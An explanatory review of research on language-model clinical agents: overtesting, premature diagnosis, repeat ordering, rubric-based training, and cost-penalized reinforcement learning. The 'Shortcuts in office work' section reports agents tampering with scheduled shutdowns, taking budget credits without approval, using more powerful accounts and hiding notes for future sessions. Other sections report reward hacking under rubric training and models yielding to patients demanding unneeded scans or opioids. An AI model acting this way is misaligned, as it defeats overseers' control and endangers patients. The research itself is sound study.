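Models differ in how many steps they take before diagnosing. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to take three, while GPT-4o-mini usually took one. Stopping after one step is fine if it settles the diagnosis, but several studies show models stopping before the diagnosis is settled.

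In the chest-pain visits, the clearest cases involve troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. A single result can mislead, so doctors repeat the test to see whether the level rises. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically seen only one of the three available troponin results. One patient, who had missed a dialysis session, had a level 39 times the normal limit. Qwen3.8-27B attributed this to his failing kidneys, which can raise troponin over the long term. It noted that a rising level would settle the diagnosis, but it never ordered the second test. After spending $93, it diagnosed chest pain unrelated to the heart. When it was given the whole record at once, it identified the heart attack.

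Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, found the same tendency in blood cancer. They gave 32 models 20 complex cases in three rounds, from the first appointment to the long-term treatment plan. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but 26% in the last, where they often missed the genetic results that determine which treatment a patient should have. Models that gathered more of the information were more accurate overall, although stronger models might be better at both. The benchmark also ended a case after too many invalid requests, so some missing information may reflect trouble with the format.

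In both of these studies, a model had to identify the right test before ordering it. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. In its 1,050 cases, findings arrive one at a time in a fixed order and at no charge. After each finding, the model either waits for the next or gives a final diagnosis. Three other language models marked the point at which the evidence ruled out every alternative, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

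All nine models that Feng and colleagues tested often answered before they had sufficient evidence. The smallest did so in 99% of cases, and several larger ones in a quarter to a half. Making the models wait for sufficient evidence in the cases they had answered too early raised accuracy in those cases by 30 to 48 percentage points. Models did worse in "thinking" mode, which let them reason at length before responding. Seven then answered early in 94% or more of cases, and the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 73% to 37%.

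Models also readily answer ordinary medical questions without enough evidence. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions. Five frontier models still picked a wrong option 53% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions.

### Too few measurements of wooden blocks

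An experiment outside medicine tests more directly whether models gather as much information as they can. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. A model could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, and the instructions explained that repeated measurements help.

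Repeating measurements can greatly reduce errors. Suppose two blocks are 9.0 and 9.5 centimeters tall. If a model measures each once, it has about a 35% chance of judging the shorter one to be taller. If it averages ten measurements of each, the chance falls to about 11%.

Everitt and colleagues first gave each model the measuring task alone, to learn how well it could do. They used the results to predict how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task, and then computed a score:

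goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (predicted result with full use of its abilities − result of random choices)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as it can, even if that is poorly, and 0 if it chooses at random. Most models scored below 1 on this task. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of building a tower than when it was the whole task. In a version with two towers, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

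Everitt and colleagues ran their experiments in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024, and stacking blocks is very different from treating patients. They also point out that developers may have trained models to finish promptly, which would compete with the goal in the prompt. A clinical agent with the same training might end a diagnostic workup prematurely.

### Ordering the same test again

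Some agents keep ordering tests without getting any new information. EDBench-CP can return only results that the hospital recorded, so an agent that orders any other test is told that no result is available and is still charged for the test. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses the same rule for 1,834 emergency visits for abdominal pain. Ordering an unrecorded test once may be sensible, since the original doctors could have overlooked a useful test, but there is no reason to order it again after being told that it has no result.

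Several models repeated such orders until they reached the 20-step limit. Hulu-Med-30A3, a model adapted to medicine, was the worst. In the visits where it reached the limit, two-thirds of its steps were repeat orders for a missing test, most often a CT scan of the blood vessels in the chest. Tests with no result accounted for 84% of its spending, so its high spending reflects repeated orders far more than a tendency to seek more information. If those tests had been free, it would have been the third-cheapest of the ten models instead of the second most expensive.

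Looping seems to occur mainly in smaller and more specialized models. In the general practice benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never repeated an action. DoctorAgent-RL, a small model trained only to ask questions and diagnose, spent 37% of its turns repeating questions.

### Which errors would a goal-directed agent make?

The instrumental argument predicts only one of the four errors, ordering too many tests. An agent that seeks a diagnosis, plans well and has no reason to consider cost should keep ordering tests as long as a result might change its answer. Plain o3 on SDBench comes closest to this description. Its prompt requested a diagnosis without mentioning cost, and o3 spent the most on tests. But a model that was only following the instruction to order enough tests would have done the same.

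The chest-pain results fit the argument less well. Those agents saw the price of every order and had instructions not to order everything, yet most spent about as much on patients with a strained muscle as on patients with a clot. If an agent were weighing each test against its goal, its spending should have varied more from patient to patient.

A goal-directed agent would avoid ordering the wrong tests, because they bring it no closer to the diagnosis. It also would not keep ordering a test that returned nothing, as Hulu-Med-30A3 did. An agent with the goal of keeping a patient under observation might repeat a test many times, but it would choose tests that return new results.

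Stopping too early counts against the argument, at least for the models in these studies. Good's theorem implies that an ideal decision maker never expects to lose by waiting for free information, but the models in the experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Everitt and colleagues often stopped without using free information. Waiting would have corrected many of the early diagnoses, so they can't be explained by the fact that an agent that cares only about the right answer can reasonably stop once no further result would change its answer. The argument's premise about planning fails for these models because they did not use the available information to get what the prompt asked for.

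Better planning should reduce looping, badly chosen tests and early stopping, but it would not by itself stop an agent from ordering too many tests if its objective ignores the burdens of testing. Overtesting could therefore become a larger share of errors as models improve. Feng and colleagues' results tentatively support this. The larger and newer models answered too early less often than the smallest one, but they often kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient. Turning on thinking mode reversed this pattern, so more reasoning does not reliably make an agent gather more information.

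## Is the excess caused by goal pursuit, imitation or training?

At least five things could make language models recommend more care than doctors do, and several may operate together. For written care plans, training and habits learned from medical texts seem more likely causes than goal pursuit. This is an inference from which explanation best fits the results, since most of the relevant studies had other purposes.

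| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model seeks information as a means to its goal | It orders a test when the result could help it reach the goal, and otherwise leaves it out |
| The model imitates cautious medical writing | It orders the usual work-up for a complaint, whatever the goal |
| Training rewarded complete answers and punished misses | It orders more after that training than before |
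| The model yields to the user | It orders more or less depending on what the user seems to want |
| The model lacks what a doctor learns at the bedside | It orders less once it has examination findings, and doctors working only from notes order more |

### How HealthBench awards points

Developers usually finish training a chatbot by grading its answers and adjusting the model toward the ones that score well. If the graders reward thoroughness and punish omissions, the model should learn to add tests. Companies keep most of their grading secret, but researchers have published many rubrics for scoring medical answers. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Some researchers also use rubrics in training.

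OpenAI's HealthBench is one of the most widely used health benchmarks. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts 79 of the conversations for Japan, explains that each conversation has its own rubric and that an LLM judges whether an answer meets each criterion. Meeting a criterion for desirable content adds points, and meeting one for an error or safety risk subtracts them.

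score for a conversation = points of all criteria the answer meets ÷ total of the positive points

The model's overall score is its average across all conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1. An invented rubric for the office worker with back pain might look like this.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that this kind of pain usually settles within weeks | +8 |
| Names the warning signs that need urgent care | +7 |
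| Suggests seeing a doctor if the pain persists | +5 |
| Recommends an MRI now | −8 |

An answer that meets only the first three criteria scores 20 ÷ 20, or 100%. If it also recommends the MRI, it scores 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. But if it recommends a thyroid test, a blood panel and a visit to a surgeon instead of the MRI, it still scores 100%, because the rubric's author did not think to penalize them.

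A model in training has no access to the rubric, so it learns to do whatever raises its score on average. Suppose that mentioning a blood panel adds 5 points in 20% of conversations, subtracts 5 in 5%, and makes no difference in the rest. Mentioning it every time then adds an average of 0.75 points per conversation, even though it is irrelevant in three-quarters of them.

### Do published rubrics penalize unneeded care?

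Grading rubrics don't consistently penalize excess. In one HealthBench conversation, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Hisada and colleagues found that several criteria in the rubric penalized straying from the question, but one gave 7 points for general lifestyle advice and another gave 7 points for listing other checks, including skin, hearing and vision. Their reviewers rewrote the two criteria that rewarded these additions.

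Some rubrics count an omission twice. In a conversation about leg cramps, an answer earned 9 points for advising the user to see a doctor within days if the cramps were severe and persistent, and lost 9 for leaving this out. Another pair of criteria added or subtracted 10 points in the same way for advice on when to seek immediate care. An answer with both pieces of advice therefore scored 38 points more than one with neither. The advice is sensible, and the reviewers kept the criteria that reward it but deleted the duplicate penalties.

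*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani et al., 2026) condenses the HealthBench criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 general ones. Several reward further care, such as consulting a clinician, planning follow-up, recommending screening, and suggesting tests when a condition might be life-threatening. One simply requires a combination of treatments. Only the criterion on antibiotics explicitly penalizes unnecessary care. Two others require tests to be appropriate for the patient, so a strict grader could use them to penalize a needless scan.

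Such lists can miss many medical errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to HealthBench questions, had another model insert one medical error into each, and scored both versions with the original rubric. The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the unaltered answer won about 60% of the comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

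The rubrics often covered advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care. They were less likely to cover additions, such as a diagnosis that nothing in the case supported. With an added criterion that specifically described sending people to urgent care unnecessarily, the grader caught 86% of those errors, so the weakness is largely in what the rubrics omit.

The clinicians who reviewed a sample of the altered answers mostly thought that needless urgency was unlikely to harm a patient. If the people who grade chatbots agree, they will seldom mark an answer down for it. The researchers' list of 13 error types includes failing to request a needed test, but it has no category specifically for requesting an unneeded one.

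The care that rubrics reward is usually defensible. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released with a chatbot for clinicians, has 1,135 criteria. *Position* (2026) checked them against medical guidelines, which supported 881 and contradicted 28. A model trained on criteria like these would learn to recommend care that is right for some patients, but would not learn well enough when to leave that care out.

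### What training on rubrics does to answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on more than 12,000 medical prompts with rubrics and compared it with the original. Every criterion in their data carried positive points. With a weak LLM as the grader, the model increasingly earned points it didn't deserve. Three stronger LLMs unanimously rejected 39% of its newly earned credits early in training and 65% by the end.

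A better grader reduced this problem, but another remained. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the answers without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern in science questions, so the cause is not specific to medicine.

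The scoring rule seems to matter a great deal. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compared ordinary yes-or-no scoring, which can give a longer answer more points just for touching on more criteria, with a version that also subtracted points for incorrect content. The version with penalties produced the shortest answers and did better on medical tests, averaging 51.5 against 49.3. Health-SCORE's rules against invented facts and wordiness also had an effect in an example the researchers published. When asked to reformat a note about a child's ear infection, the original model added examination findings that nobody had reported, and the trained model did not.

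So rubric training doesn't inevitably make a model pad its answers. But a penalty for incorrect content does not cover unnecessary tests when the medical content is accurate. *MedUPS* (2026), which trains models on uncommon cases, scores each answer out of 14, with up to 6 points for matching what happened in the published case, 4 for relying on the evidence given, and 2 each for detail and completeness. The score does not account for the burden a test places on the patient.

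There is less evidence about commercial models. Advisory Board (2026) reports that clinicians gave feedback on ChatGPT Health's answers more than 600,000 times, and that this helped shape how the tool encourages users to follow up with clinicians. That is consistent with the tool often advising an appointment for minor complaints, though the feedback presumably affected many other behaviors too. These studies make the training explanation plausible, but none counted tests before and after training, so they don't show how much of the models' extra spending it accounts for.

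### Habits learned from medical writing

The models in the *NEJM AI* cost study spent three times as much as doctors, so simple imitation of practice can't explain the excess. But models learn from what doctors write, which differs from what doctors do. A textbook chapter on fatigue lists every test that might be useful, and a published case report usually describes a patient whose unusual test turned out to matter. Few people write about tired patients who felt better in a month without any tests.

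Several results fit this account. Agents on the chest-pain benchmark ordered much the same tests for patients with a strained muscle as for patients with a clot in the lung, as they would if they were following a memorized work-up. The models in the Choosing Wisely study made most of their errors on ECGs and thyroid ultrasounds, which doctors also overuse. In Bucharest, a model chose narrower antibiotics than the doctors did, perhaps because medical writing warns against broad ones more consistently than doctors avoid them.

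Imitation and training are hard to tell apart from a model's behavior alone. Doctors write the rubrics and give the feedback, so a model could learn to list tests either from the text it imitates or from how its answers are scored.

### A bias toward doing nothing

Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from failing to act, should push models away from overtesting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave LLMs and people the same moral dilemmas. The models usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than people did. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the bias also appeared in more realistic dilemmas.

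In medicine, this bias would lead to too little care, because a model would be reluctant to order a biopsy or start a drug. The bias can't explain expensive care plans, though it might contribute to the severe omissions in the NOHARM benchmark. We also don't know what a model would treat as inaction in a clinic. Adding a blood test to a written plan takes no effort and harms nobody directly, and leaving out a standard test may look like the bolder choice.

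Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. If this carries over to medicine, it would help explain why models reject unneeded tests when asked about them directly but include them in open plans, which contain no yes-or-no question. An easy check would be to ask both "Does she need an MRI?" and "Can she safely go without an MRI?" A model that merely leans toward "no" would advise against the scan in the first case and for it in the second. The older finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 said "yes" too often about emergency patients suggests that the bias may not carry over.

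### Roles and colleagues' suggestions

Framing can change a model's advice about the same patient. GPT-4 favored growth hormone when given the role of an endocrinologist and opposed it when given the role of an insurer. The model could have been imitating the two professions, which write differently about such cases. But goal pursuit is an equally possible explanation, because the role implies whose interests the answer should serve, and one case isn't enough to tell which is right.

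In a separate experiment described by Harvard Medical School, Isaac Kohane chose which patient in each of 200 simulated pairs should have priority and asked three models to do the same. After he showed the models some sample decisions as guidance, GPT-4 agreed with him more often, but Claude agreed less often. Operators who use examples to make a model more restrained may therefore need to check that the examples had that effect.

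A doctor's suggestions have a large effect on a model's plan. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases, first without and then with an expert's possible diagnoses and next steps. Although the models were told to do their own analysis, the proportion of runs in which a model's plan included at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20% to 54%.

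Following an expert is often sensible, so the researchers also wrote notes in which a clinician had missed the diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps. These notes influenced GPT-4o the most, raising the share of the harmful steps it proposed by 34 percentage points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the increase was at most about half a point. Telling the models that the clinician was uncertain greatly reduced the copying.

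A doctor who lists a defensive scan may therefore get a plan that includes it and mistake this for independent support. The study measured overlap and harm but did not count unneeded tests, so it doesn't show whether plans became longer overall. It does show that some models adopt a course of action from the person they are working with. A model aiming only to help the patient would do this only if the suggestion was good.

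### Patients who insist

Patients can have a similar effect. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in the role of doctor. An LLM played patients who demanded care that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for a strained back. The patients kept asking through ten exchanges, with tactics such as expressing fear or citing studies. The doctor models had the relevant guideline in their instructions.

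| Request | Conversations in which the model gave in |
|---|---|
| CT scan for headache | 44% |
| Antibiotics for sinusitis | 38% |
| Opioids for back pain | 27% |

The results depended far more on the model than on the tactic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never agreed to a request, and Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but agreed to the scan 52% of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest that the models' training text describes the dangers of opioids vividly, while the harms of a needless scan are delayed and diffuse. The researchers ran these conversations in October 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

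Every patient in the experiment insisted, so there is no baseline for patients who don't. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which studies patients who hold beliefs about their own diagnosis, includes two kinds of patient without such a belief as a control. A similar control here, using patients who don't insist, would show how much of the 44% comes from pressure and how much from a general willingness to scan.

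Yielding to users can also lead to too little care. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations in which a user defends an unsafe belief over five messages. The models agreed with the belief in 6% of answers to the first message and 76% of answers to the fifth. They did worst when users played down their symptoms and resisted seeing a doctor. Most of the models were small or openly available, and the most resistant, GPT-5.4 mini, gave unsafe answers 22% of the time overall. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that, in the test of ChatGPT Health, the odds of less urgent advice were about 12 times as high when someone in the conversation minimized the symptoms.

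Yielding to users would therefore lead to extra tests only for those who want them. The cost study used doctors' notes with no patient pressing for anything, and the models still recommended more. At most, they may have treated a request for a care plan as a request for a substantial one. In real use, with worried patients, yielding could add to any existing excess.

### What the notes leave out

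The least worrying explanation is that the agents lack bedside information, since a careful doctor with only the notes might order the same tests. There is some direct evidence for this, as ChatGPT Health overrated the urgency of minor complaints much less often when it had test results and vital signs.

This explanation probably can't account for all of the excess. In the cost study, the instruction to economize made the plans much cheaper without adding any information to the notes, although some of the dropped tests may have been reasonable for a doctor who had not seen the patient. The explanation also fits poorly with the chest-pain agents, which could ask for examinations and still spent almost as much on muscle pain as on clots.

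### Shortcuts in office work

The best direct evidence on whether current agents do things because they are instrumentally useful comes from outside medicine. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computer tasks that a remote office assistant might do. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, it could tamper with a scheduled shutdown, use an account with more computing power, or hide notes for its future sessions.

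The researchers ran each model three times on every task under each of eight conditions, then checked the state of the computer to see what the agent had done. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The table gives the rates under five of the conditions, some of them calculated from differences that the researchers report.

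| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, official procedure works, success is critical | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless for the task | 0.5% |

The last two rows matter most for the instrumental argument because permission was the same in both. The difference between them suggests that agents took the shortcut partly because it helped. The effect of blocking the official procedure also supports this. In most of the cases, the agent had tried that procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that behavior alone doesn't reveal a model's motives, and they saw no coherent planning against users' intentions.

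These results are only loosely relevant to clinical agents. None of the tasks measured whether an agent gathers too much information, and most of the conditions forbade the shortcut, whereas a clinical agent allowed to order tests breaks no rule by ordering an unnecessary one. We therefore can't use the 5.1% to estimate how often such an agent would overtest. The conditions that permitted the shortcut are the closest match, and they show that usefulness can influence what an agent does even when no action is forbidden.

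A medical parallel to the blocked condition is a patient whose symptoms remain unexplained after every sensible test, which leaves an agent with no approved way to find a diagnosis. If agents overtest because they are pursuing a diagnosis, they should do it most with these patients, whereas an agent following a memorized work-up would stop once it had ordered the listed tests.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

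Researchers could adapt the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts to a clinic. Each agent would see two versions of the same patient with back pain, one in which an MRI finding could change her treatment and one in which she has firmly refused every treatment the scan could lead to. Half the agents would have the goal of finding out what is wrong, and half of keeping her as healthy as possible. An agent that orders tests as a means to its goal, and ignores their burdens, should behave as follows.

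| Goal | Result could change treatment | Result could not change treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what is wrong | Orders the MRI | Orders the MRI |
| Keep her healthy | Orders the MRI | Does not order it |

A model working from habit would make the same choice in all four cases. Varying how broad the goal is, but not whether the result matters, would be less informative, since a model might write a longer plan just because the request sounded bigger. The goal in the prompt for Microsoft's SDBench, for instance, was only to get enough information to reach a diagnosis.

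Changing the price of tests would help distinguish these explanations if researchers recorded which tests the agent stopped ordering. Aran and colleagues changed the instructions about cost, not the prices, and reported how much spending fell. If one scan became ten times as expensive and nothing else changed, an agent weighing costs against its goal would still order it for patients in whom it was likely to matter, whereas a model that had learned only to sound thrifty might stop ordering it for everyone.

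A prompt about malpractice needs a similar variation. Suppose a model orders more scans after reading that the hospital recently lost a lawsuit over a missed tumor. It may be trying to protect the hospital, or it may have learned to associate lawsuits with extra scans from its training text. Some runs should therefore use a prompt in which the hospital instead lost a lawsuit over a needless scan that led to a harmful biopsy. A model trying to protect the hospital would then order fewer scans, while one following the association would still order more. The cost study and the chest-pain study both mention defensive medicine, but neither varied who would take the blame.

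The penalty for missing a disease is easiest to vary in training. Researchers could train copies of one model with different penalties and have each decide whether to test or treat patients with known probabilities of disease. In the earlier invented example, an agent that gave missed disease five times its proper weight tested more people who were probably well, but treated people without testing them if their probability of disease was above 16%. A model that had learned only to produce longer lists would add tests for both groups. In a related experiment, *ConRub-Med* changed the penalty for incorrect statements, but it measured the quality and length of answers.

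The most direct check on training would be to compare the same model before and after developers adjust it to people's preferences. Some companies release both versions of their open-weight models. The earlier version doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would give it the start of a doctor's note and let it continue with the plan. If it listed as many tests as the finished chatbot, the habit would have come from the text it was first trained on. If the tests appeared only afterward, the adjustment would be responsible. It might have taught the model to write long lists, or it might have given the model a goal of never missing a disease, which the model pursued by ordering tests. Running the finished chatbot through the four cases above would help to show which.

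## What reduces overtesting without missing disease?

Several methods make agents spend less on tests in simulations, and some also make their diagnoses more accurate. Researchers have tried them almost entirely on patients who were ill, so we know little about how they would affect people who are better off without tests.

### A panel with a budget

Developers can change how an agent orders tests without retraining its underlying model. In Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), Nori and colleagues have one language model play five doctors.

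| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Ranks the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between those diseases |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help |
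| Dr. Checklist | Makes sure that test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent |

After a debate, the panel questions the patient, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. The budgeted version also has a cost tracker, which estimates the price of each proposed test and keeps a running total. The panel can cancel an order after seeing the estimate.

In the hand-sanitizer case, the panel spent $795, while o3 working alone spent $3,431. Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have swallowed something toxic in the hospital, so the panel asked him about it before ordering any tests. Dr. Stewardship's job is to make the panel consider whether it could get the same information more cheaply, and asking the patient is often the cheapest way.

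| System, all using o3 | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

More than half of the saving appeared even without a budget, so the panel must have been choosing tests better, not just running out of money. Without the budget, the panel solved two more cases in every 100, at around $117,000 per extra correct diagnosis. That is only about six of the 304 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. The savings also persisted in the 56 newest cases, which the developers had not used while designing the system.

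Debate by itself probably doesn't save money. Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, tested three other systems in which several models discuss each case. They spent an average of $51 to $62 per patient, while the researchers' own single agent spent $24 and was more accurate. MAI-DxO may have done better because one of its roles, Dr. Stewardship, is there to object to poor-value tests, but Nori and colleagues compared whole configurations, so we can't tell how much that role contributed.

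*GraphDx* leaves less of the decision to the language model. It uses a map, built with LLMs, that links diseases to findings and tests and includes cost information. A fixed calculation scores the evidence and plans the next test, while the LLM only interprets and writes the text. Across three models, this cut test costs by 20% to 54% and raised the rate of successful diagnosis from 50–68% to 79–93%. Unlike an LLM told to be economical, the calculation accounts for cost every time, but it will also repeat any mistake in the map for every patient.

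### Training with a price on tests

Developers can also make tests count against an agent during training. The simplest objective is:

score = reward for a correct diagnosis − λ × total cost of the tests

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much each dollar matters. Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 1 point and the only remaining test is a $500 scan. If λ is 0.0001, ordering the scan subtracts 0.05 points, so the agent should order it only if it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 5 percentage points. If λ is 0.001, the scan has to raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points, and the agent will usually stop without ordering it. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much a correct diagnosis is worth, which is $10,000 with the smaller weight and $1,000 with the larger.

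In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained an agent this way on hospital patients with one of four abdominal diseases. They scaled the prices so that ordering every test would cancel the reward for a correct diagnosis. The penalty lowered spending per patient by 9%, from $1,428 to $1,296, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.3%. For diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, accuracy fell from 82% to 75%. That drop may be chance, since the test set had only about 240 patients, but a small change in the average can hide a larger loss for one disease.

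Peng and colleagues reported larger savings. Rewarding only the final diagnosis gives a wasteful work-up the same score as an efficient one, so they designed a training method to fix this. When the agent is uncertain which action to take, the method runs each option forward a few steps and rewards the agent if its choice led to a better result than the alternatives. Each result earns credit for a correct diagnosis, minus separate penalties for the number of tests, their price and requests for tests that have no result. The researchers also removed each penalty in turn.

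| Version of the agent | Correct | Tests per patient | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three penalties | 53.1% | 2.1 | $36.65 |
| No penalty for the number of tests | 51.9% | 4.1 | $78.40 |
| No penalty for price | 52.1% | 2.2 | $79.20 |
| No penalty for unavailable tests | 50.6% | 4.9 | $62.50 |

The penalties roughly halved spending without making the agent less accurate. Without the price penalty, it ordered about as many tests but chose more expensive ones.

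The savings look less clearly worthwhile at a second hospital. There, a rival agent that tests more diagnosed 34.2% of 952 patients correctly at $263 per patient, while the cheaper agent diagnosed 30.1% correctly at $17 per patient. Peng and colleagues prefer the cheaper agent, but the rival's extra spending comes to about $5,900 for each additional correct diagnosis, which could be worth paying when the disease is serious. However, some of the extra correct diagnoses may have been overdiagnosis, because the diagnoses at that hospital include liver and kidney cysts, which are usually harmless.

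### Better test choice without a price

An agent can also become more economical without being penalized for the price of tests. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent for correct diagnoses and gave it a smaller bonus for ordering tests that appeared in the original case report. A test earned the bonus only if the agent's leading diagnosis was no further from the truth after the result. A small penalty discouraged repeat tests. The table shows results on 100 rare-disease cases.

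| Agent | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 46% | $841 |
| o3-mini | 62% | $1,162 |
| MedAction | 70% | $1,011 |

The trained agent was more accurate than o3-mini and 13% cheaper. It cost more than its base model because it investigated for longer, but only about $710 more for each extra correct diagnosis. A clinician who didn't know which model had ordered the tests judged 18% of those from an earlier, smaller version of the agent to be redundant, compared with 49% before training.

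Hsu and colleagues also describe two ways the training went wrong. When they gave partial credit for tests that resembled the documented ones, the agent learned to order similar tests that did not help with the diagnosis. Without a term in the objective to keep its choices varied, the agent tended to order the same common panels whatever the patient's symptoms. Training can therefore produce uniform work-ups like those the chest-pain agents ordered, although those may have had a different cause.

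### Penalties that go too far

A cost penalty can also teach an agent to skip tests that patients need. Bani-Harouni and colleagues showed this by retraining their agent with an extremely high penalty for a complete blood count. The share of patients for whom the agent ordered the test fell from 19.2% to 2.5%. Its diagnoses also got worse, and macro-F1, a score that gives each disease equal weight, fell from 81.3 to 77.8. The agent was clearly responding to the penalty on that particular test, not just ordering fewer tests overall.

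The invented disease from earlier shows how much damage a heavy penalty for testing can do. The test's actual burden on the patient is 0.05 units of health, but the designers can set the agent's penalty for ordering it to any value.

| Penalty for the test | Orders the test when the probability of disease is |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55% to 48.7% |
| 0.05 units (the true burden) | 1.1% to 46.2% |
| 0.5 units | 6.1% to 23.1% |
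| 0.8 units | Never |

With a penalty of 0.5 units, a patient with a 5% probability of disease gets neither the test nor treatment, and loses about 0.35 units on average. A patient with a 1% probability lost only about 0.01 units when the agent ignored the test's burden. The heavy penalty also leads to overtreatment, because the agent treats patients whose probability of disease is above 23.1% without testing them first. A hospital that tracked only the number of tests would count both effects as improvements.

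In practice, some agents stop testing altogether. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, studies a rule that gives each available test a score:

score of a test = expected reduction in uncertainty − λ × price

The agent orders the test with the highest score and stops when no test scores above zero. Bingham notes that many methods for choosing tests order nothing once they include a cost penalty. A budget doesn't prevent this, because it sets a maximum on spending but no minimum.

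One of Bingham's experiments also shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. The task was to predict which intensive care patients would die in the hospital. Testing cost $22 per patient with the stopping rule and $74 with every test, and accuracy was almost identical (86.9% and 87.0%). But 86% of the patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. Macro-F1, which here gives deaths and survivals equal weight, was 0.625 with the rule and 0.671 with every test. The savings probably came at the expense of recognizing some of the patients who died.

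Rules that consider one test at a time can also miss the value of a pair of tests. In the group where 0.2% have the invented disease, a single test is worthless because one positive result is not enough to justify treatment. An agent that valued only the next test would therefore never order the first one. But if everyone who tests positive has a second test with independent errors, two positives raise the probability of disease to 39%. Treating those people gains about 0.014 units per person in the group, before subtracting the burden of testing. Such cases may be uncommon, since Bingham found that looking one step ahead worked as well as the best possible plan in 97% of 600 small artificial problems.

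### Price is a poor guide to harm

The two studies that trained agents with price penalties used very different prices. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a Boston hospital's list of charges, while Peng and colleagues used US government fee schedules.

| Test | Hospital charges | Government fees |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan | $1,306 | $29.73 (abdomen and pelvis) |
| Comprehensive metabolic panel | $636 | $10.56 |
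| Complete blood count | $71 | $6.47 |

A CT scan costs as much as 18 blood counts on the hospital's price list but fewer than five on the government's. An agent would learn different trade-offs from each list, even though the scan's radiation dose and the blood count's needle stick are the same in both cases.

Price can also be a misleading guide to a test's risk. On the hospital's price list, an ultrasound costs almost as much as a CT scan and an MRI costs nearly four times as much, yet only the CT scan exposes the patient to ionizing radiation. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical agent would have to consider risk, discomfort and delay as well as cost.

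The price of a test also leaves out the follow-up it leads to. An objective that counts only the price of an ECG before cataract surgery, for instance, could include less than a tenth of the total cost. A better objective would also subtract the expected harm and cost of follow-up, including follow-up of false alarms. For most tests, designers would have to estimate these from limited data.

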